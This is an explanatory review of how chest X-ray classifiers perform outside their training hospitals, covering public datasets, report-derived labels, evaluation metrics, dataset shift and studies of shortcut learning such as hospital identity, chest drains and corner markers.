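# How well chest X-ray classifiers work outside the hospitals and labels they were trained on

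## The task, the datasets and what an in-domain test measures

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list. A finding is anything a radiologist might note in a report, such as fluid around a lung (pleural effusion), air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), a collapsed area of lung (atelectasis), or a tube or pacemaker. Most classifiers of the past decade are deep neural networks trained on large sets of X-rays labelled with their findings.

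Researchers usually test a chest X-ray classifier on held-back images from the collection it was trained on, where it tends to score well. It often scores worse on images from other hospitals, and researchers disagree about why. The disagreement depends on details that a headline score doesn't show: where the labels came from, which metric the researchers reported, and how exactly the two sets of images differed.

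### One image in, one score per finding out

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) defined the task in the form that most later work has kept. Each image x has a list of labels y = (y₁, …, y_K), one per finding, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The first version of the dataset had eight findings and an expanded version had fourteen. An image with none of these findings has all zeros, and an image can have several findings at once, as is common. Of the 13,307 images labelled with effusion in the expanded version, 9,348 have at least one other finding.

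The network reduces the image to a long list of features and combines these into one number z per finding. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts each z to a score p between 0 and 1. The sigmoid acts on each finding separately (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*). The scores therefore need not add up to 1, and a high score for effusion does not lower the score for pneumonia.

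Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss. For one image and one finding, the usual loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which shrinks as the score p approaches the label y. Averaged over many similar images, the loss is lowest when p equals the share of them labelled positive. An ideally trained network therefore outputs p(y = 1 | x), the probability that *the labelling process behind the training data* would mark the finding as present on image x. This output reflects whether the patient has the disease only as far as the labels do.

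### Five public datasets

Most of this research relies on four large public datasets, as Rafferty and Rajan (2025) note in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. A fifth is much smaller but matters because radiologists labelled every image in it.

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains radiographs of inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, and its patients came in through the emergency department, according to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Rafferty and Rajan mistakenly call it intensive-care data. ChestX-ray14 is the expanded version of Wang and colleagues' collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) contains chest X-rays that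 18 radiologists had reported on at one hospital in Alicante, Spain. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) contains 18,000 images drawn at random from a larger pool at two hospitals in Hanoi.

| Dataset | Images | Patients | Years | Views | Who or what made the labels | Share with an effusion label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 224,316 | 65,240 | 2002–2017 | Frontal and lateral | Rule-based program reading reports; radiologists for the small validation and test sets | 40% |
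| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 377,110 | 65,379 | 2011–2016 | Frontal (67%) and lateral (33%) | The CheXpert program and a second one, NegBio, both reading reports | 23% |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1992–2015 | Frontal | Text-mining programs reading reports | 12% |
| PadChest (Alicante) | 160,868 | 67,625 | 2009–2017 | Frontal, lateral, a few rib views | Physicians for 27,593 reports; a neural network for the other 82,338 | 8% |
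| VinDr-CXR (Hanoi) | 18,000 | Not reported | 2018–2020 | Frontal, postero-anterior only | Radiologists looking at the image: three per training image, five per test image | 4% |

A lateral view shows the chest from the side. In a frontal view, the X-ray beam runs either from back to front (postero-anterior, PA) or from front to back (antero-posterior, AP). Staff take AP views mostly when patients cannot stand, and these views make the heart look larger than it is.

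The last column counts studies (a study is one examination, with one or more images) for CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and images for ChestX-ray14 and the VinDr-CXR training set. The tenfold range is large even allowing for this difference. Some of it must come from the patients, because a collection with only PA views leaves out most people too ill to stand, and fluid around the lungs is common among them. Some may also come from the labelling. We cannot tell from the counts alone how much each contributes, and much of the later argument is about this ambiguity.

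### How a sentence becomes a label

The first four datasets have report-derived labels, which software or physicians took from the radiologist's report. VinDr-CXR has image-derived labels, which radiologists assigned by looking at the image without any clinical information about the patient.

The CheXpert labeller matters most here because two of the five datasets depend on it. This program processes the impression, the short summary at the end of a report, in three stages. Irvin and colleagues illustrate it with a report describing a "diffuse reticular pattern", a net-like shadowing of the lungs. The radiologist added that such a pattern can occur with "atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change", and wrote "no focal consolidation" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air).

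In the first stage, the program searches for mentions using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled. Here it finds one mention each of Lung Opacity (the reticular pattern), Pneumonia (the infection) and Consolidation.

Next it classifies each mention using rules based on the sentence's grammar. It checks for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again, and counts a mention that matches no rule as positive. The "or" makes the infection uncertain, the "no" makes the consolidation negative, and nothing qualifies the reticular pattern, so it is positive. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". The uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude" has to run first, because a negation rule keyed to "exclude" would mark the pneumothorax as negative.

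The last stage combines all mentions of a finding in the report. The finding is labeled positive (1) if any mention is positive, uncertain (u) if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative (0) if all are negative. A finding that is never mentioned is left blank. The example report gets 1 for Lung Opacity, u for Pneumonia and 0 for Consolidation, while Atelectasis and Cardiomegaly are blank. The radiologist did call the outline of the heart and its surroundings unremarkable, but the program counts that remark under a different label, Enlarged Cardiomediastinum.

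For many findings, blanks are by far the most common output. About 20% of the Boston reports record atelectasis as present, 0.4% record it as absent, and roughly three quarters don't mention it. Irvin and colleagues count blanks as negatives in their training labels, so a network trained on them learns to treat unmentioned findings as absent. Researchers must also decide how to count uncertain labels. When Irvin and colleagues counted uncertain atelectasis as present, their network reached an AUROC (a ranking score explained below) of 0.858 on the validation set, against 0.811 when they counted it as absent.

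Johnson and colleagues ran the same labeller on the Boston reports. They applied it to the impression where there was one (83% of reports) and otherwise to the findings section or the end of the report. Among the large public datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR therefore come closest to a change of hospital without a change of labelling. But the match is imperfect. The labeller's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect) for identifying uncertain mentions of pneumonia was 0.82 on Stanford reports and 0.47 on Boston reports. Part of the gap may come from how the labeller was checked, because Irvin and colleagues had two radiologists agree on 1,000 random reports, whereas Johnson and colleagues had one radiologist check 687 reports chosen to cover the range of findings. Still, rules written around one hospital's phrasing probably fit another's less well.

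CheXpert's small evaluation sets have a different kind of label from its training set. Three radiologists labelled the 200 validation studies from the images, and a majority vote of five radiologists determined the labels for the 500 test studies. Because the dataset has labels from two sources, readers need to check which source a published score was measured against.

### What the scores measure

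For example, a network might score ten images, two of which show an effusion. The two positive images get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the eight negative images get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. The positive image scores higher in 15 of the 2 × 8 = 16 pairs here, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The exception is the pair in which the positive image scores 0.6 and the negative image scores 0.7. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

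A clinic needs a yes-or-no answer, so it needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the network calls four of the ten images positive. It correctly identifies both effusions, for a *sensitivity* of 2/2, and six of the eight negative images, for a *specificity* of 6/8. Its *precision*, the share of its positive calls that are right, is 2/4. A threshold and the sensitivity and specificity it produces are together called an *operating point*. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) uses the threshold at which sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate by the most, which is 0.6 in this example.

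The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) summarizes precision as the threshold falls and the network finds more of the positive cases. At a threshold of 0.9, the network makes one positive call, which is correct, so precision is 1. At 0.6, it makes three positive calls, two of them correct, so precision is 2/3. The average of the two precisions is 0.83.

*Calibration* asks whether the scores work as probabilities. The ten scores average 0.41, yet only 20% of the images show an effusion, so this network overstates the risk about twofold. (A full check makes the same comparison within bands of low, middling and high scores.)

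Two changes to the example show how these measures can diverge. The first halves every score, and the second replaces each negative image with ten copies, giving a mix of images that a clinic might see where effusions are rare.

| | Original | Every score halved | Ten times as many negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
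| Specificity at threshold 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Precision at threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | No positive calls | 0.09 |
| Average score / true share | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.02 |

After the halving, the network ranks patients as well as before but misses every effusion. Adding the extra negatives does not change AUROC, sensitivity or specificity, but nine in ten alarms are now false. A paper that reports only AUROC would show no change in either case. Performance measures can also differ widely on real data. For consolidation in CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.9 and an AUPRC of 0.44 on the same test set.

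AUPRC has no general advantage over AUROC for rare findings, although Rafferty and Rajan recommend it for them. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this mathematically, and also shows that AUPRC can favour improvements in the groups of patients where the finding is already more frequent. AUPRC is also hard to compare between hospitals because it changes with the share of positives, even if the network separates positives from negatives equally well. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) advises reporting discrimination (how well a model ranks, which AUROC measures), calibration and clinical utility separately.

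### Three ways for the data to change

Statisticians describe a dataset by its joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting image x together with label y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Dataset shift is any difference between p(x, y) in the training data and p(x, y) in the data the network is used on. Cohen and colleagues, using older terminology, classify these differences by which factor of p(x, y) changes.

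In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The images look different, but a given image would still get the same label. New scanners are the usual example. About 40% of the PadChest images came from one scanner and about 60% from another, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) simulated a scanner change by varying that mix. A change in the patient population also counts, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a new disease arriving in a pandemic.

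*Prevalence shift* is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but lungs with pneumonia look the same as before. A classifier's ranking of patients remains valid after the shift, but its probabilities become wrong, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Suppose an image is four times as likely among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4 before seeing the image and 4 × 1/4 = 1 afterwards, so the probability is 50%. If 2% have it, the odds after seeing the same image are 4 × 2/98, and the probability is about 8%. A network trained at 20% prevalence will still output 50% for this image when prevalence is 2%.

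*Concept shift* is a change in p(y | x) because the labelling differs. For example, if a heart takes up 52% of the width of the chest, radiologists who call anything above 50% enlarged will label it enlarged, while those who use a 55% cutoff will not. A network that gives the same answer for that image in both places will be wrong in one of them, even if it measures the heart perfectly.

The boundary between prevalence shift and concept shift depends on how prevalence shift is defined. Roschewitz and colleagues hold p(y | x) fixed, while the usual definition holds p(x | y) fixed. These definitions conflict in the pneumonia example, where the change in p(y) lowered p(y | x) for the same image from 50% to 8%. When p(y) changes, both can stay fixed only if the image determines the label with certainty. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) bases the choice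 between them on where the label comes from. If it comes from a laboratory test, the disease causes the image's appearance, and p(x | y) should be stable. If a person assigns the label by looking at the image, the image causes the label, and p(y | x) should be stable instead. Labels taken from radiology reports don't fit neatly into either case, because the radiologist may also know the blood results.

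The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Recalibrating the scores corrects for prevalence shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it can make the results worse if the real cause was a new scanner. Moving a classifier from one hospital to another usually changes several factors at once.

### What a random split by patient guarantees

An in-domain test uses held-out images from the same hospital and labelling source as the training data. An out-of-domain test changes the hospital, the labelling source or both. By this definition, if a network is trained on CheXpert's report-derived labels, testing it on CheXpert's 500 radiologist-labelled studies is an out-of-domain test, even though all the images come from Stanford.

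The standard in-domain test uses a random split by patient. Wang and colleagues shuffled the patients of ChestX-ray14 and put about 70% of the data into training, 10% into validation and 20% into testing, keeping all of each patient's images in the same set. Splitting by image would be a serious error because a network could score well by recognising patients it had already seen. PadChest patients have 2.4 images each on average, and one has 119.

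Done properly, such a split gives a fair estimate of performance on more of the same: further patients from the same departments, on the same mix of machines, in the same years, with labels from the same process. In 2017 that estimate ranged from an AUROC of 0.66 for pneumonia to 0.87 for hernia in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In 2025 Rafferty and Rajan, averaging over six findings on PA views, got in-domain AUROCs of 0.85 on CheXpert, 0.89 on MIMIC-CXR, 0.92 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.94 on PadChest with the best of seven networks. There is nothing wrong with these numbers as answers to the question the test poses. (Castro and colleagues add one caution: a test set that developers consult again and again gradually stops being unseen.)

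An in-domain test is only guaranteed to estimate performance on data from the training distribution, p(x, y). A random split gives the test data the same peculiarities as the training data, so the test can't reveal a network's reliance on them. If chest drains often appear with pneumothorax in the training images, they also do in the test images, and a network that detects the drain instead of the pneumothorax still scores well. If the labeller misinterprets a certain phrase, the same error affects the labels in both sets, and a network that reproduces it scores higher than one that classifies those images correctly. The test also can't show whether calibration would hold in another population, because the development and test patients come from the same one.

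Even the test sets that come with the datasets can differ from the training data. Johnson and colleagues built the MIMIC-CXR test set from patients whose reports a radiologist had reviewed, and they had picked those reports to cover all the findings. As a result, 89% of test studies show some finding, against 77% of training studies. In VinDr-CXR, interstitial lung disease appears on 1% of training images and 7% of test images. The labelling procedure also differs between the two sets, and the patients' median recorded age is twelve years lower in the test set. A score on either dataset's test set therefore includes the effect of a small shift from the training data.

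### Three explanations and what would separate them

Researchers offer three main explanations for why a network with a high in-domain score does worse elsewhere. The first is that the network has learned shortcuts, cues such as a drain or a hospital's way of processing images, which accompany the finding at the training hospital but not at the next. The second is that "pneumonia" means different things in different datasets, so the network is tested on a target it wasn't trained to predict. The third is that the network still ranks patients well at the new hospital and only the threshold is wrong, because it was set for other patients and other machines.

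These explanations can all be true of the same network, but they predict different test results. If shortcuts are the cause, AUROC should fall at a new hospital even when the same radiologists label both sets of images by the same rules. If the labels are the cause, AUROC should fall when only the labelling source changes, and most of the loss should disappear once the labels agree. If thresholds are the cause, AUROC should stay about the same while sensitivity and specificity change, as they did when every score in the example was halved.

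One question is how much accuracy falls when researchers hold the labels fixed. Another is what closes the gap in practice, since training on data from more hospitals, removing shortcuts, relabelling and resetting thresholds each make sense under only some of these explanations. The last is what a clinic with its own patients and machines can learn from a test run somewhere else.

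## The view that models learn the hospital instead of the disease

The training loss depends only on how well the scores match the labels, whatever part of the image the scores come from. If the pneumonia label is almost thirty times as common in one hospital's images as in another's, recognising the hospital is an effective way to predict pneumonia, and probably easier than spotting a faint shadow in a lung. A network that does this is still doing what it was trained to do, which is to approximate p(y = 1 | x), where x is the whole image, including the lettering in the corner, the tubes in the chest and the texture left by the scanner.

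### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They knew of no earlier study that checked whether neural networks for radiology work on images from hospitals other than those they were trained on. They gathered 158,323 frontal X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH (the ChestX-ray14 images), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network.

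The share of images labelled with pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The paper gives two reasons for the high figure at Mount Sinai. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels were also looser, because the program that read the reports there counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist raised it only as a possibility.

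Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017, and trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They split the patients from these two hospitals 70/10/20 into training, tuning and test sets, and used all the Indiana images for testing. The table shows the AUROCs for pneumonia and their 95% confidence intervals, with in-domain tests in bold.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
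|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.773 (0.766–0.780) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | **0.802** (0.793–0.812) | 0.862 (0.856–0.868) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.733 (0.703–0.762) | 0.805 (0.796–0.814) | **0.931** (0.927–0.936) | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital. Harder patients can't be the whole reason, because on the same Mount Sinai images and labels, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at the NIH scored 0.695. But the Mount Sinai network had learned Mount Sinai's looser labels, so this gap could come from the labelling as much as from shortcuts.

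The bottom row is better evidence for shortcuts. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana, the largest drop in the table. The 0.931 is also odd, because it is far above the network's score at either hospital alone. Training on both hospitals barely changed the ranking of patients at Mount Sinai (0.805 against 0.802) and did not improve it at the NIH (0.733 against 0.750).

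### An AUROC of 0.86 without looking at a lung

A hypothetical model that ignores the image explains the oddity. It gives every Mount Sinai patient one score and every NIH patient a lower one. Across the two full datasets, the higher score would go to 91.5% of the images with pneumonia (14,515 of 15,868), because they come from Mount Sinai, and the lower score to 79.9% of the images without pneumonia (110,767 of 138,648), because they come from the NIH.

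A random pair of one positive and one negative image falls into one of three cases, and a tie counts half towards the AUROC:

- The positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH. This happens in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs, and the model orders them correctly.
- Both images are from the same hospital. This happens in 25.2% of pairs, and the model ties.
- The positive image is from the NIH and the negative one from Mount Sinai. This happens in the remaining 1.7% of pairs, and the model gets them wrong.

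The AUROC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857. In general, if a is the share of positives from the hospital with more disease and b is the share of negatives from the other hospital, sorting by hospital gives

AUROC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2.

Zech and colleagues tested this trivial model on their pooled test set, which has a slightly different mix of patients, and got 0.861 (0.855–0.866). At either hospital alone, it would score 0.5 because every pair would be a tie.

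The same breakdown into pairs also applies to the real network. In three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the two X-rays come from different hospitals. The network scored 0.931 overall but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals, so it must have put about 98% of those mixed pairs in the right order, and sorting by hospital also gets 98% of them right.

Some of that success is legitimate, because Mount Sinai's inpatients were sicker and a network that reads only lungs would also tend to score them higher. The two single-hospital networks give an idea of the size of this effect, since neither could have learned which hospital had more pneumonia. By the same arithmetic, the NIH network ordered about 79% of the straddling pairs correctly and the Mount Sinai network about 89%. The share rose to 98% only when the training data contained both hospitals and the difference in prevalence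 between them.

Recognising the hospital would greatly help a model predict the pneumonia label. The odds of that label are 14,515 to 27,881 at Mount Sinai and 1,353 to 110,767 at the NIH, so knowing the hospital changes the odds by a factor of about 43, and few signs in a lung change them as much.

### Engineering the difference in prevalence

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in all five, and men and women had pneumonia equally often. The datasets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The last column below gives (a + b)/2 for each mix.

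| Prevalence at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana | AUROC from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) | 0.76 |

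When disease prevalence was equal across the hospitals, the network scored the same in Indiana as on the pooled test. As prevalence became more unequal, in either direction, the network's score rose on the pooled test but not in Indiana. This was an experiment and not just an observation, because the researchers set the link between hospital and disease themselves and kept the rest of the design fixed.

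Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to establish whether the single-hospital networks did worse there. If one of those images moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would drop by 1/39, or 0.026, about as much as the NIH network lost between its home test (0.750) and Indiana (0.725). Zech and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of cases may have hidden a decline. The sample is also too small to establish whether widening the difference in prevalence made the networks worse in Indiana. The scores there fell from 0.732 to 0.641, but the two confidence intervals overlap over about half their width.

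The objection doesn't undermine the main result. The pooled network's Indiana interval ends at 0.885, well below 0.927, where its in-domain interval starts, and the gap is even wider for the most unequal mixes. The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 on the pooled test doesn't involve Indiana. But the 39 cases do call for a narrower conclusion than the usual retelling. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. As far as so few cases can show, the shortcut inflated its in-domain score without making it worse at detecting pneumonia than the networks trained on one hospital.

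### Recognising the hospital is easy

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis only if it can recognise the hospital, and this is easy. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

Part of the signal comes from a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, since its style varies between hospitals. Cropping the corners would not help much. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress their images.

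Rafferty and Rajan repeated the exercise in 2025 with four of the large public datasets, using only PA views so that the projection could not reveal the source. Their network identified the source of almost every image from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and of 90% of those from CheXpert. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. They conclude that diagnostic models *may* exploit the features that distinguish the datasets.

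A network can be trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray, which shows that the image contains this information, but a network trained to find pneumonia does not necessarily use it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about large pretrained models: being able to identify the hospital from a model's internal features "does not itself demonstrate shortcut reliance". It cites an experiment on tissue slides in which a correction to the features reduced the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. This suggests that the diagnosis hardly depended on the hospital information, even though that information had been easy to read from the features.

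A cue must also predict the label to be useful. A network trained only on Stanford images gains nothing from recognising Stanford, because all its training images come from there. Hospital identity can be a shortcut only when the training data come from several hospitals, so it can't explain why the NIH network lost accuracy at Mount Sinai. A network trained at one hospital can only use shortcuts that vary within it, such as the ward, the scanner or a tube.

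Zech and colleagues found one possible shortcut by accident. A network could tell portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department to help predict it. Yet the formula from the two-hospital example gives an AUROC of only 0.51 for predicting pneumonia from the department alone. The prevalences are too close, and too few of the images came from the emergency department, for the cue to help much.

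Better evidence comes from changing the cue while keeping the anatomy the same, or from breaking the link between the cue and the label. The engineered datasets broke that link for hospital identity. Other researchers have used both methods for cues that occur within hospitals.

### Chest drains

A chest drain, the standard treatment for pneumothorax, is a tube through the chest wall that lets trapped air escape. On an X-ray it is often easier to see than the pneumothorax itself. A network that relies on drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and will tend to miss the untreated ones, who are in the most danger.

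In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for the drained cases and 0.77 for the undrained ones.

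These numbers aren't fully consistent. The paper reports drains in 80% of the test pneumothoraces. If both groups were compared with the same negative images, the overall AUROC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. A drain share of about 60% would fit better, and later annotations of NIH test images put it at 63%. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the drain share.

The effect appears in more than one dataset and with more than one annotator. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on Stanford's CheXpert dataset. They tested them on 300 pneumothorax images with drains and on 300 without, each time against 300 images showing neither pneumothorax nor drains. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without on CheXpert images, and 0.81 and 0.66 on NIH images.

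The change of hospital thus lowered the score by about 0.04 where a drain was visible and about 0.11 where it wasn't. The drain was a useful cue at both hospitals, so testing at a second hospital may not reveal that a model relies on it. The cases with drains also raised the NIH score, so a test set with fewer of them would have shown a larger drop.

A sceptic could still say that drained pneumothoraces are simply easier to see, perhaps because doctors drain the large ones. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, provide two results that count against this. First, their networks gave higher scores to images with a drain even among patients labelled as having *no* pneumothorax, where size can't be the reason. (Some of those patients may have had a small leftover pneumothorax that the label missed, but this is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.)

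The second result concerns why pneumothorax classifiers in earlier research performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In the annotated CheXpert images, about half of the pneumothorax patients of either sex had a drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23% of men and 15% of women had one. A network that relies on drains should therefore raise more false alarms in men. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant. Balancing the drains should have had little effect if the networks had relied only on the appearance of the lungs.

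The same study found a second possible shortcut, heart monitor cables in images labelled for atelectasis. The researchers grouped test images by the network's internal features and checked 100 images each from the best and worst groups. Among patients *without* atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images the network handled worst and 10% of those it handled best. Among patients *with* atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst-handled images and 99% of the best. Cables seem to raise the network's atelectasis score whether or not the patient has the condition. The evidence is weaker than for drains because the researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled the cables themselves and did not test the effect of adding or removing them.

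### Larger models and their inner layers

These experiments used moderately sized networks trained for the task on one dataset. Many newer classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from huge image collections, but the drain problem persists. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) finds that a pneumothorax classifier built on one such model, MedImageInsight, is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other when patients are split by whether they have a drain. Even with better features, training still rewards relying on the drain because it predicts the label.

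General-purpose models rely on similar shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model that accepts both text and images. When the model was prompted to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images, one of the visual concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which indicate that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

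Two 2026 studies looked for shortcuts inside the networks. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays together with medical text. They froze its image network and attached 17 *linear probes*, small classifiers that each try to predict the disease from one layer's output. The depth at which the probes become confident shows where the useful information becomes available. Earlier experiments with artificial cues had found that small local marks take effect in late layers, while noise across the whole image takes effect in early ones.

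The probes for pneumothorax on NIH images followed the pattern for local marks. Their confidence stayed low and flat through the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose, and among patients without pneumothorax it ended higher for those with a drain. On PadChest, confidence rose as early as the third block, which would fit a cue spread over the image, such as scanner noise. But one of the two scanners contributed only four pneumothorax cases to that test, and its images also carry an "R" in the corner, so the study does not settle which kind of cue it was.

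MedCLIP's AUROC was 0.840 on NIH images with drains and 0.812 on those without, a far smaller gap than in the earlier studies. This isn't evidence of progress, because Pedersen and colleagues included both positive and negative images in each group. Every image in the drained group has a drain, so the drain can't help a model rank them, just as sorting by hospital can't help inside one hospital. The drain labels were also unreliable. A program produced the labels for patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected.

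Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for the component that reads text in the corner of an image. A vision transformer cuts each image into patches, 196 in this case, and its *attention heads* set how much weight each patch gets at each stage. One of the 144 heads concentrated on the top-left corner in 62% of 200 COVID-19 images and 79% of 200 NIH images. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue, this head's attention to the lungs rose by half in the affected images and stayed the same in the others, which shows that the head responds to the text.

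Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether diagnoses depend on the corner text by disabling the head in a classifier trained on CheXpert. Predictions changed in 4.9% of the images where the head attended to the corner and 5.2% of the rest. Disabling three suspicious heads at once changed 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that the network stores the corner text redundantly, so such tests can't detect its use. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the classifier doesn't use the text. The head was also first found in a network trained on everyday photographs, which could not have learned to connect a hospital's lettering with a disease, and this counts against a learned shortcut. The study is good evidence that transformers detect corner text, but it doesn't establish whether they use it in diagnosis.

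### COVID-19 and the lettering in the corner

Moving a marker directly tests whether a network uses it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) applies this test to COVID-19 detectors like those many groups published in 2020, often with near-perfect scores. Those groups typically took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their images of healthy people or patients with other illnesses from another. The paper recreates this design with 408 positive images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14 as negatives, so anything that distinguishes the two collections also predicts the label perfectly.

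The network did very well on images from the same sources as its training data but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. Replacing the left-right marker in a negative image with the one from a positive image raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The reverse swap divided the positive image's odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up into the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. Neither the marker swaps nor the shoulder edit changed any lung tissue.

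DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so network size did not explain it. The labels were a more plausible cause, because the Spanish ones came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. The networks had still learned some signs of the disease. A second network, trained to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, altered the markers and image borders but also the haziness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19.

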